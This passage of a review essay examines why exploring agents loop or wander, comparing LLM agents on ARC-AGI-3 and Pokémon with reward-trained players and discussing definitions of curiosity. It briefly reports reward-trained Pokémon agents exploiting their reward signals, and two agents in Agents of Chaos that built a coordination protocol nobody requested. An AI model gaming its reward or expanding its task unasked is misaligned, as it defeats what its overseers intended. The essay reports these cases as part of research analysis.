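Once a loop has started, the repetition itself can keep it going. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), which studied ordinary text generation, found that each time a sentence appears, the model becomes more likely to write it again, especially if the sentence was probable in the first place. In Pipis and colleagues' puzzle, this effect appeared when only one training example in a thousand consisted of a loop. The model's probability of going back to the start rose toward 1 as it looped. Without those examples, the probability stayed about the same.

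An agent's prompt usually contains its own earlier actions, so the same thing could happen there. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) stopped agents at points where their history already contained repeated actions, then asked various models for the next action. Among the models that completed the test, a language-model judge found that between 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 59% (Llama 3.1 70B) of the next actions conflicted with that history, for instance by repeating the action. The study didn't test the same histories with the repetition removed, so it shows that models often fail to break a loop, but not that the repetition makes such errors more likely.

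Overconfidence may also play a part. *TIDE* found that the entropy of an agent's actions, which is low when one action is much more probable than the rest, was lower during loops than outside them. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues report that entropy starts to fall tens or even hundreds of turns before an agent begins to repeat itself. They detect the fall early enough to intervene by comparing the entropy of recent actions with that of runs without loops. The early fall suggests that overconfidence isn't just a result of exact repetition, though it could still result from near-identical commands that don't yet count as a loop.

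Lost memory must explain why some agents repeat themselves. In *TIDE*'s household chores, the current observation doesn't show what the agent has already found, and removing the history reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which rewards early success, from 62.9 to 0.7. Most of the benefit came from the last five turns, though, so remembering more added little. In the frozen-lake task, where the whole situation is always visible, several models did worse with their history than without it.

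The Wikipedia game is stronger evidence that memory isn't the only problem. Every prompt listed the pages already visited. Ziomek and colleagues read a sample of games closely and found that the models' reasoning mentioned the repetition in nearly every loop, but the models often continued anyway.

### When false feedback helps

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found that giving an agent camera images instead of an exact description could, oddly, reduce loops. OpenAI's o1 directed a robot arm to solve a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, some of which lock others in place. It chose which part to move and had 20 moves to free the last one. It solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with either kind of input, but reached that rate after 11 moves with plain colour images and 15 with the exact description. This was despite misreading the result of a move about 22% of the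 time from images and 5% from the description.

With only ten trials per condition, that difference could be chance. Zenkri and Brock therefore ran a simulation with GPT-4o in which they sometimes reported the opposite of what a move had done. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 23% of trials. Its success rate peaked at almost three times that level when 40% of the reports were false, then fell as more of them were false. Loops, which they defined as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs twice in a trial, appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate reports. They were least common when 40% of the reports were false, appearing in about a quarter fewer trials.

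A plausible explanation is that when a part won't move, an accurate description stays the same, so the model gets almost the same prompt and gives the same answer. A false report changes the prompt. The link between loops and success is only a correlation, though, and both models are now old. The result also casts doubt on GPT-4o's reasoning. Reports that are wrong 40% of the time carry very little information (at 50% they would carry none), yet the model did better with them than with accurate ones. With four parts and 20 moves, varying its choices may have been enough to succeed.

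### Training a preference for the untried

Steering an agent toward what it hasn't tried should work better than giving it false information. Pipis and colleagues tested a version of this on the puzzle where the model kept choosing the same path. In the training examples, they lowered the probability of any visited path by 0.1 and split that amount among the unvisited ones. After one visit, the visited path has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225.

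With this change, the model never repeated a path when it took its most probable action, and it reached the goal every time. A small preference was enough because the model's errors were also small. However, the puzzle has only five paths, and the model had access to its complete history, which an agent usually lacks when it works for thousands of steps.

### A loop in which every step looks new

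An agent that remembers only the last k states it has visited, and always moves to a state not in its memory, cannot repeat a cycle of k states or fewer, but it can repeat a cycle of k + 1. For example, suppose k = 3 and four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring. When the agent has gone from A round to D, it remembers only B, C and D, so it can move to A again and keep circling.

| Step | Room entered | Rooms in memory | New, according to memory? | New in fact? |
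|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | yes | yes |
| 2 | B | A | yes | yes |
| 3 | C | A, B | yes | yes |
| 4 | D | A, B, C | yes | yes |
| 5 | A | B, C, D | yes | no |
| 6 | B | C, D, A | yes | no |
| 7 | C | D, A, B | yes | no |

By the time the agent returns to a room, it remembers only the three others it has visited since, so it can walk the ring forever and every step will look new. A longer memory doesn't solve the problem, because a ring of 41 states can still trap an agent that remembers 40.

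If the agent earns 1 point for each new state, it can earn 1 point per step on the ring forever, as much as if it discovered a new room at every step. Real exploration usually earns less, because the agent sometimes has to walk back through rooms it remembers. Training on this reward would therefore teach the agent to stay on the ring. An agent that only follows a prompt isn't trained on the reward, but its memory gives it no reason to leave either.

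Few agents keep exactly the last k states, but many lose old information in other ways, such as when the scaffold drops early turns from a full prompt or replaces them with a summary. If a summary leaves out a failed attempt, that attempt looks new to the agent again. *TIDE* had four small models summarise their history on the same five sets of tasks, and scores fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task set. The study doesn't show whether forgotten attempts caused the drops.

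### Persistent novelty and its price

An agent needs persistent novelty to rule out such loops, meaning that nothing counts as new again after the first visit. If an environment has N states and each gives 1 point on the first visit only, the agent can earn at most N points. Repeating a cycle of any length earns nothing after the first lap. JAMEL's reward for running new code works this way.

The scaffold can keep the record outside the prompt, so the model doesn't have to reread it. But how well the record works depends on how it defines a state. If the observation includes a turn counter, every state looks new, as discussed earlier with DORA.

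Persistent novelty also never gives an agent a reason to revisit a useful place for its own sake. Suppose a junction leads to three dead ends. Once the agent enters one, the only way out is through the junction, which is no longer new. If it judges each move only by the novelty of the next state, it has no reason to leave. It needs either to look at least two steps ahead, to see that the junction leads somewhere it hasn't been, or to have a separate way to return to promising places, as Go-Explore does.

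One of Gemini 3's Wikipedia games shows why return visits can matter. At steps 9 and 15, the model was on the Parthenon page and clicked on Athens both times. At step 26 it was there again, but this time its reasoning mentioned the loop, and it chose Ephesus instead and went on to win. A ban on revisiting pages would have prevented the loop, but also the visit on which the model found a way out.

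A count-based bonus is a compromise because it shrinks with each visit to a place, which discourages loops, but still gives the agent some reward for returning. However, the bonus keeps shrinking even if the place has become more useful since the last visit.

Another option is to record each combination of place and action. The agent can then earn a reward for going back to the junction and taking another exit. This fails when circumstances change. If the agent tried a locked door before it had the key, trying the door again doesn't count as new, even though it would now open.

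Including the agent's possessions in the state solves the locked-door problem but greatly increases the number of states. A house with 10 rooms and 5 objects that the agent can carry or leave behind has at least 10 × 2⁵ = 320 states. With 20 objects, it has more than 10 million. The agent could spend an entire run picking things up and putting them down in new combinations without ever repeating a state.

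### Wandering

That agent is wandering rather than looping, which means it keeps doing new things that bring it no closer to its goal. A loop detector won't flag this, because the number of distinct states keeps growing. An agent can therefore have a low loop ratio and still fail. On *TIDE*'s household chores, the model Phi-4 spent just 0.2% of its actions in loops but completed only 25% of the tasks. Some of its failures may have had causes other than wandering, such as a misunderstood instruction.

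*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that were told to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They kept replying for at least nine days and ended up designing a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

The best measurements of wandering come from the joint testing exercise. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of different commands it tried rose by about 142%, while its average score fell by about 39%. Variety probably wasn't the only cause of the lower score. A high temperature also produces more faulty commands, and failed runs tend to last longer, leaving time for more commands.

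Raising the temperature is still a common remedy for loops, and it breaks many of them. In the puzzle where the model favoured one path for no good reason, a higher temperature raised its success rate from 44% to about 99%. It worked less well in a version of the puzzle with a hard choice, because randomness got the model out of the loop but didn't help it find the right path. At a temperature of 1, the model took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly.

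Duan and colleagues raised the temperature only when an agent showed signs of looping. This reduced the loop rate from 26.7% to 22.9% for one model and from 13.7% to 8.2% for another. Having the agents summarise their history instead reduced it to 24.5% and 9.6%, respectively. Summaries preserved the success of strong models better than raising the temperature did, which suggests that the small models in *TIDE* may have written poor summaries.

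The table shows which remedies should help with which problem. Some entries are inferred from the arguments above and have not been tested directly.

| Remedy | Same action repeated | Long cycle of states | Wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | often breaks it | may break it | can make it worse |
| Memory of the last k states | prevents it | prevents cycles of up to k states | no help |
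| Persistent record of states | removes the reward for it | removes the reward for it | can make it worse |
| Summary of the history | helps somewhat | depends on what the summary keeps | unclear |
| Judging new options by their likely use | little help alone | little help alone | helps |
| Step limit or option to give up | ends it | ends it | ends it |

To avoid wandering, an agent needs some estimate of whether a new action is likely to be useful. DORA's preference for likely actions is a simple estimate of this kind, and so is Intelligent Go-Explore's check for whether a state is "interestingly new". Neither prevents loops without a record of what the agent has already tried, so an agent needs both the estimate and the record.

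If nothing else gets an agent unstuck, stopping early at least saves tokens. On the harder of two sets of cybersecurity puzzles, Model E used its entire allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs, and doubling the allowance hardly improved its success rate. Model F stopped early in about 40% of its failed runs and used far fewer tokens. But Model E, which got stuck more often, solved more of the easier puzzles (67.5% against 56.5%).

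## How do novelty-seeking agents compare with players trained on reward?

A reward-trained policy usually starts with no knowledge and learns a single game over millions of steps. A language-model agent starts with general knowledge from its training text and often plays for only a few thousand steps, with its weights fixed. Many reward-trained players are rewarded for reaching new places, and most language-model players have no novelty objective, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of novelty-seeking. When one player does better than another, the cause may be its objective, its memory, its prior knowledge or a stronger model.

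| | Reward-trained policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of the game | millions of steps or more | thousands to tens of thousands of steps |
| Cost | little per step, but many steps | much more per step, because each decision calls a large model |
| Transfer | usually needs new training for a new game | the same weights can play the next game |
| Typical failures | exploits a flaw in the reward, or never finds the reward | misreads the screen, loops, or acts on a false belief |

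Some systems combine the two, as Motif did in *NetHack* by training a policy on a language model's judgements.

### *Pokémon Red*: a reward for new screens

In *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game from 1996, the player crosses a map of towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and wins badges from eight gyms. Peter Whidden, a programmer, trained an agent to play it with PPO and described the results in a 2023 video. His software stored screens from the game and rewarded the agent for reaching any screen that differed from every stored one by more than a set number of pixels.

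The agent stayed in the starting town, where animated water and grass and walking characters changed enough pixels to keep producing "new" screens. This was a mild version of the noisy TV problem. Whidden raised the threshold so that animation alone no longer counted as new, and the agent began to travel. In a later version, he stopped comparing screens and rewarded new map coordinates, which animation can't change. That agent reached Cerulean City, on the far side of a maze-like cave called Mt. Moon.

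Rewarding new screens gave the agent little reason to build a strong team, so Whidden also rewarded the total level of its creatures. In one game the agent put a creature into storage at a Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams. The total dropped, the agent lost a large amount of reward at once, and it avoided Pokémon Centers from then on. Whidden fixed this by ignoring decreases in the total level.

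Whidden's agents played for more than five years of game time across many parallel copies of the game. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, which Marco Pleines, Whidden and colleagues published in 2025, describes a policy that got as far as completing Cerulean City. The researchers removed or changed parts of the reward and found that agents exploited particular signals. That same month, a group that included David Rubinstein and Whidden reported that a policy with under 10 million parameters had finished the whole game, with some simplifications. Reward training can therefore produce an agent that finishes a simplified *Pokémon Red*, but only after people have written many rewards specific to that game.

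### Language models play *Pokémon*

Anthropic tested its Claude models on *Pokémon Red* in February 2025. Claude 3 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges over tens of thousands of actions. When Anthropic streamed the game publicly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 78 hours in Mt. Moon. At one point it tried to get out by letting all its Pokémon faint, on the assumption that the game would then move it to the town beyond the cave. The game instead returns a defeated player to the last Pokémon Center used, so the model ended up back the way it had come.

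That failure differs from the one in Whidden's starting town. Claude knew roughly where it needed to go, but it read the screen poorly and lost track of where it had been. The scaffold gave it editable notes, a navigation tool and some information from the game's memory.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical companion to *Pokémon Red*, in May 2025. Its scaffold, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, gave the model a text map of the areas it had seen and separate helpers for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. The run took about 813 hours, and Zhang kept changing the scaffold during it. A second run, in which the scaffold stayed the same throughout, took about half as long.

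Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes two mistakes. The model's general knowledge misled it into spending hours looking for a drink that the player needs in a later remake of the game but that doesn't exist in the original. And once its history grew well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans, so a long memory didn't help it explore.

Later models needed fewer decisions. In the GPT Plays Pokémon project, OpenAI's o3 finished *Pokémon Red* in about 18,000 steps and GPT-5 in about 6,500. A step is one decision by the model and can include several button presses. Both models had access to data from the game's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, the 2004 remake, using a scaffold that gave it only the screen image.

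These runs don't allow a fair ranking of the models, because the scaffolds differed and the developers sometimes changed them. Whidden's agent had to discover that Mt. Moon leads to Cerulean City, which a language model may have read in one of the many *Pokémon* guides on the web.

### Games with no stated rules or goal

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, built ARC-AGI-3 to remove that advantage. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out numbers, letters and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and avoided similarities to existing games.

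Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basic idea. The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful first-time human player completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent's score for that level is roughly

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the official test stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions. At that limit a completed level is worth about 4%.

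Every action an agent takes to find out what a button does therefore lowers its score, while thinking does not. An agent that visits every state it can reach may complete many levels and still score close to zero.

The Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. A score of 100% is therefore well above the average person's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

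### When random play beat a language model

In July and August 2025 the Foundation held a preview competition with three public games and three private ones. It ranked agents by the number of private levels they completed and also calculated an efficiency score. This table shows three of the results from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

| Agent | Levels completed | Actions | Efficiency score |
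|---|---|---|---|
| Learned action predictor (winner) | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Graph explorer | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Language model with code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned during play which actions change the screen, and then favoured them. In one public game it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which objects responded. It was trained on whether the screen changed, which is a simpler signal than novelty. For example, switching a light on and off changes the screen every time, but shows nothing new after the first cycle.

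The language-model agent used GPT-4.1 to write code that played the game. It completed the fewest levels of the three but had the second-best efficiency score, because it took less than a twentieth as many actions as either of the others. The early levels are also the easiest, so levels that need few actions make up more of a short run.

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, compared agents that were each allowed 4,000 actions per game. On the private games, random play completed 6 levels, GPT-4.1 with code completed 5 and their graph explorer completed 10. The GPT-4.1 figure comes from a single run, so a gap of one level means little. ARC Prize acknowledged that random search could solve some preview games too easily. For the full benchmark, it limited how often random play may solve a level, normally to once in 10,000 attempts.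 Still, GPT-4.1's general knowledge evidently gave it no clear advantage over random play on these games.

### How the graph explorer works

The graph explorer learns no weights and receives no reward. It keeps a map of the game and always heads for the nearest thing it hasn't tried:

1. It divides each screen into regions of a single colour and hides anything that looks like a status bar. Otherwise a countdown of remaining moves would make every screen look new, as a turn counter does to DORA's filter.
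2. It turns the remaining picture into a short code that identifies the state. If the same picture comes up again, the agent recognises it.
3. In games played by clicking, it treats each region as one possible action, which leaves far fewer choices than 4,096 separate cells. It ranks the regions in five tiers by how much their size, shape and colour make them look like buttons.
4. If the current state has untried actions in the tiers now open, it picks one at random and records where it leads.
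5. If there are none, it follows the shortest known route to a state that has some.
6. If no such state is within reach, it opens the next tier and starts again.

This resembles Go-Explore, except that the agent has to return to earlier states by playing the game. It can rely on its routes because the preview games are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result.

Rudakov and colleagues added these parts to a random player one at a time. Dividing the screen into regions raised the number of completed levels in the public games from 3 to 7. Preferring untried actions in the current state helped only once the agent could also plan a route back to unfinished places. In the game as66, the preference alone slightly reduced the number of completed levels, to 4, but the agent completed 7 when the route-finding step was added.

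The agent completed 30 of the 52 levels across the six games with its full allowance of up to 96,000 actions per game. It struggles when a level has many states. In one game it completed each of the first five levels in a few hundred actions or fewer, then needed about 69,000 for the sixth. In another it never got past the second level. The agent also doesn't use what it learned on one level in the next, so even after finding out which object opens a door, it begins the next level with an empty map.

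### A reset that never counted as tried

Rudakov and colleagues' competition entry completed 12 private levels, compared with a median of 16 in their later runs. They traced the difference to a bug that kept the software from marking an action as tried if it restarted the level.

Suppose the nearest untried action is two moves from the start and restarts the level. The agent walks there, takes the action and returns to the start. Its map still marks that action as the nearest untried one, so the agent walks there again, and nothing in the game will break the cycle.

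Persistent novelty prevents such loops only if the scaffold records every outcome. Here the map was persistent and the agent followed it correctly, but the scaffold did not record one kind of outcome, so a rule designed to prevent repetition led the agent to repeat itself.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. The next table tracks scores on the semi-private set of 55 games, which the Foundation uses to test commercial models. Most figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard-harness scores for October and November and attributes other scores from those months to the adapter.

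| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between two harnesses, or scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The table doesn't name the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the Provider Adapter.

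The ranking depends on the harness, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Fable 5.2 leads without it. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it didn't reach its score through exhaustive search. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

The cost is still high. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 per game at most.

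### What retained reasoning changed

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had finished much longer games. Its researchers reviewed the records of play and traced the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

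OpenAI ran the model again, this time retaining its reasoning and using compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

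The same pattern shows up in ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

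Thinking harder on each turn raised the model's score by 24 points when it lacked its earlier reasoning, but made almost no difference when it had that reasoning. Under the Standard harness, the model probably spent much of its effort recovering conclusions it had already reached. Thinking harder also made the runs cheaper, because the model finished games in fewer actions.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", according to The Decoder. He considers this acceptable if the companies report the settings and the cost clearly.

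The scaffold in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan moves. This is more demanding than WorldLLM's written theory because a program makes definite predictions that can be proved wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with this scaffold, up from 13.3% with the official harness. Part of that gain came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100% with its own agent system, apparently on the public set. The baseline matches the model's score on the harder semi-private set, so the two figures may not be comparable.

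High public scores also call for caution because anyone can study the public games and design a scaffold to suit them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another game. The scores on private games are better evidence that memory helps in general.

### Did anyone ask these models to seek novelty?

The language models tested on ARC-AGI-3 apparently aren't told to seek novelty. The official prompt from March begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest tells the model how to format its answer and that the harness will carry its reply forward. It doesn't mention exploring, curiosity or new states. A later change, announced in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, invited the model to keep notes for itself but added no novelty objective. OpenAI says the models aren't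 told that the score depends on how many actions they take, and can't see the score while they play.

The leading open systems look similar. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-weight model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. The agent tests ideas about a game by taking short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that outlast the model's context. Frieder states that the system has "no learned exploration policy". One of the selected entries did use weights trained by reinforcement learning, but not on the test games.

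Players trained on reward explore because they can't win without finding out how the game works. They try an unfamiliar object when the result would help them choose between two ideas about the rules, and they stop exploring once they know enough. The graph explorer would instead try every remaining object in reach.

A prompt doesn't show how a model was trained, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have rewarded exploration during training, or trained their models on similar games. The Foundation suspects that models were trained on its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Training on many similar games could teach a model to explore well without any novelty reward, much as LaMer did on a smaller scale.

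### People and trained agents in Crafter

ARC-AGI-3 compares people with language models. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead compared people with reward-trained agents and included no language models. Both groups played Crafter, a simplified relative of *Minecraft* in which players gather materials, make tools, find food and fight monsters on a map that changes with each new game.

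The researchers analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older, who played for up to 20 minutes. The participants learned what the buttons did but received no goal and saw no score. The trained agents all used the same learning algorithm for a million steps, with 13 runs of each kind, and differed in their reward:

- NovelD earned a reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, with RND as its measure of novelty.
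- APT earned a reward for entropy, meaning that it should spread its visits over as many different states as possible.
- The third agent earned 1 point for each achievement, such as making a tool, the first time it managed it in a game, plus small rewards for gaining health and penalties for losing it.

On average, adults did better than NovelD and APT on all five measures of exploration, including map coverage and achievements unlocked. The agent rewarded for achievements beat NovelD and APT on most measures and roughly matched the adults on achievements per game. That comparison favours it because its reward was almost the same as the score. Even so, the result shows that the same algorithm could have learned much that the agents trained on the two general-purpose rewards did not discover.

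The agents also needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. At the pace the researchers report, 20 minutes of human play is about 6,000 steps, compared with a million for each agent.

Curiosity may explain part of that lead, but prior knowledge must explain some of it too. About 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played *Minecraft*, and even those who hadn't would know that trees give wood. The agents had to learn such things from scratch, although they received a list of the objects in view, which people had to identify from the image.

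Lidayan and colleagues also found that people who unlocked more achievements had visited a greater variety of states and had more empowerment, meaning more control over what happened next. Information gain didn't predict success. An agent can raise it by trying every action in every state, and in Crafter most of those actions do nothing. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so the researchers suggested rewarding variety early and control later. These are correlations, and players may gain control because they are good, rather than do well because they have control.

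APT, the agent trained to seek varied states, reached less varied states than the other trained agents. It maximised an estimate of variety in its own internal representation, but the researchers counted states by what the player was facing and carrying. As with Whidden's screens and coordinates, an agent that does well by one definition of "new" can do badly by another.

### Objective, memory, knowledge and model strength

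Only some of these comparisons change one thing at a time.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: novelty or entropy, then achievements | Crafter, algorithm, training length | the achievement reward did better on most measures |
| Memory: a route back to untried actions | preference for the untried, 4,000 actions | 4 levels of one game became 7 |
| Memory: retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% became 38.3% |
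| Memory: Standard harness, then adapter | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | 62.7% became 98.6% |
| Model: GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | semi-private games, little or no retained reasoning | 7.8% became 62.7% |

The objective matters most for agents that learn from scratch, because it is their only guide and a poor one can keep them in the starting town. For language-model agents, memory and model strength account for the largest measured differences, and both improved without any novelty objective. A stronger model also seems to make better use of what it remembers. Better memory added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games and 36 points to the stronger GPT-6 Astra's score on the harder ones.

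The effect of prior knowledge is the hardest to isolate. Language models had read about *Pokémon*, which let them finish it in thousands of decisions, whereas trained policies needed years of game time. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that models have not read guides to, but they can still draw on what they have learned about puzzles, programming and earlier games. That knowledge alone was not enough in 2025, when GPT-4.1 had much of it and did no better than random play.

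Nobody has yet run the most direct test of novelty-seeking in these games, which would run one strong model twice with the same memory and budget, once with an instruction or bonus for novelty and once without. With scores already at 98% or more, a novelty bonus has little room to improve them and could easily lower them, since every extra action counts against the player. The experiment would be more informative with harder private games or a model that still fails under the Standard harness.

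## Is a novelty-seeking language model curious, and how could one test it?

Models such as GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without being told to seek novelty. Whether that makes them curious depends on the definition of curiosity. Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues propose a strict one in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper from November 2026, and argue that current language-model agents don't meet it.

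The researchers start from the fact that a language model in use is a fixed function that takes a prompt and returns probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature or keeping the best of several answers changes how the scaffold draws from those probabilities, and fetching documents changes the prompt, but none of these changes the function. The researchers call these methods interaction-level exploration. They contrast them with model-level adaptation, in which some part of the agent gets better at predicting its environment. That part could be the language model, a list of written hypotheses or a small separate network.

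### Five commitments

They set out five requirements, which they call commitments:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own text don't count.
2. **Update from interaction.** The predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes, and not because of earlier training or documents it looks up.
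3. **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What the agent has learned outlasts the context window.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent sets its own questions.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone else has chosen. The fifth applies only to open-ended work, where nobody supplies the question.

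Their example is an agent studying a new material. If it explores by sampling, it generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its prompt. If it is curious, it keeps competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment and runs the most informative one. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses predict the same melting point, but only one predicts that the material conducts electricity. Measuring the melting point can't distinguish them, so its expected information gain is zero, while a reliable conductivity test gains one bit.

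By this standard, CDE fails the first commitment, because its bonus measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer. Reflexion has an agent write reflections on failed attempts and read them before the next one, and Voyager stores working pieces of code for reuse. Both store past experience, but neither scores predictions about the environment, so neither can choose an action because it would improve a prediction. WorldLLM, which writes a theory of a game, meets the first four commitments with its language model's weights frozen. It fails the fifth because people specified what its hypotheses could be about.

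The verdict on WorldLLM shows that the third commitment is less strict than it sounds. The researchers accept prediction error as a measure of expected improvement, and WorldLLM's best version was rewarded for prediction error. An agent with that reward can still get stuck watching a noisy TV, which is why Schmidhuber abandoned it in 1991.

### Three objections

One objection is that models already do in-context learning, in which their predictions improve as observations build up in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can meet the first two commitments, but reply that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context, and that nothing makes the model choose actions for what it would learn from them. They add that changing the prompt or the sampling can't fix either problem.

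The point about memory holds for a model on its own, but not for one with a good scaffold. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their program-writing scaffold from the last section with GPT-6 Astra, whose weights were frozen, in MazeBench, a 3D world of 256 rooms. Around action 2,600, the agent learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. It still remembered this roughly 25,000 actions later, when it reached a new ice maze, although its scaffold had condensed its context at least 20 times. It added the maze's layout to its program, planned a route of 38 actions and correctly predicted the result of each one.

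The point about choosing actions is harder to settle. The researchers say that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the model lacks it. Their conclusion on choosing actions goes further than this rule allows. Zeng and colleagues also report that their agent used extra queries to distinguish between competing explanations before it risked a life on an answer. But the agent needed the right answer to win, so the task alone could explain those queries.

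A second objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. The researchers reply that interaction isn't enough, because an agent can observe without learning. That is correct, but they also claim that a current tool-using agent doesn't measurably improve a prediction from what it observes. The ice maze is a direct counterexample to this claim, and the study they cite for it, by Engländer and colleagues, counted how often agents used planted solutions and didn't measure predictions.

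The last objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. The reply is that the weights change between training episodes, too late to affect what the agent investigates next. This is true of ordinary training, but the second commitment doesn't require new weights. Training can also teach a model to gather information within an episode, as LaMer does, and the researchers acknowledge that such methods complicate their account.

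A narrower version of their claim still holds. Some agents can now meet the first, second and fourth commitments, but the evidence doesn't show that an ordinary language-model agent will choose an action for what it would learn when the task gives it no reason to.

### A frozen model as the judge of learning

Developers could try to supply that reason with a reward based on in-context learning. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict what happens in many related environments when an agent acts at random. They froze it and used its predictions to reward a separate policy. One of their rewards for an observation is

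r = Σ [log p(later result | full history) − log p(later result | history with this observation hidden)],

where the sum runs over the rest of the episode. If seeing the observation raises the probability of one later result from 0.5 to 0.8, that result adds log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. Static doesn't help to predict anything later, so it adds nothing on average.

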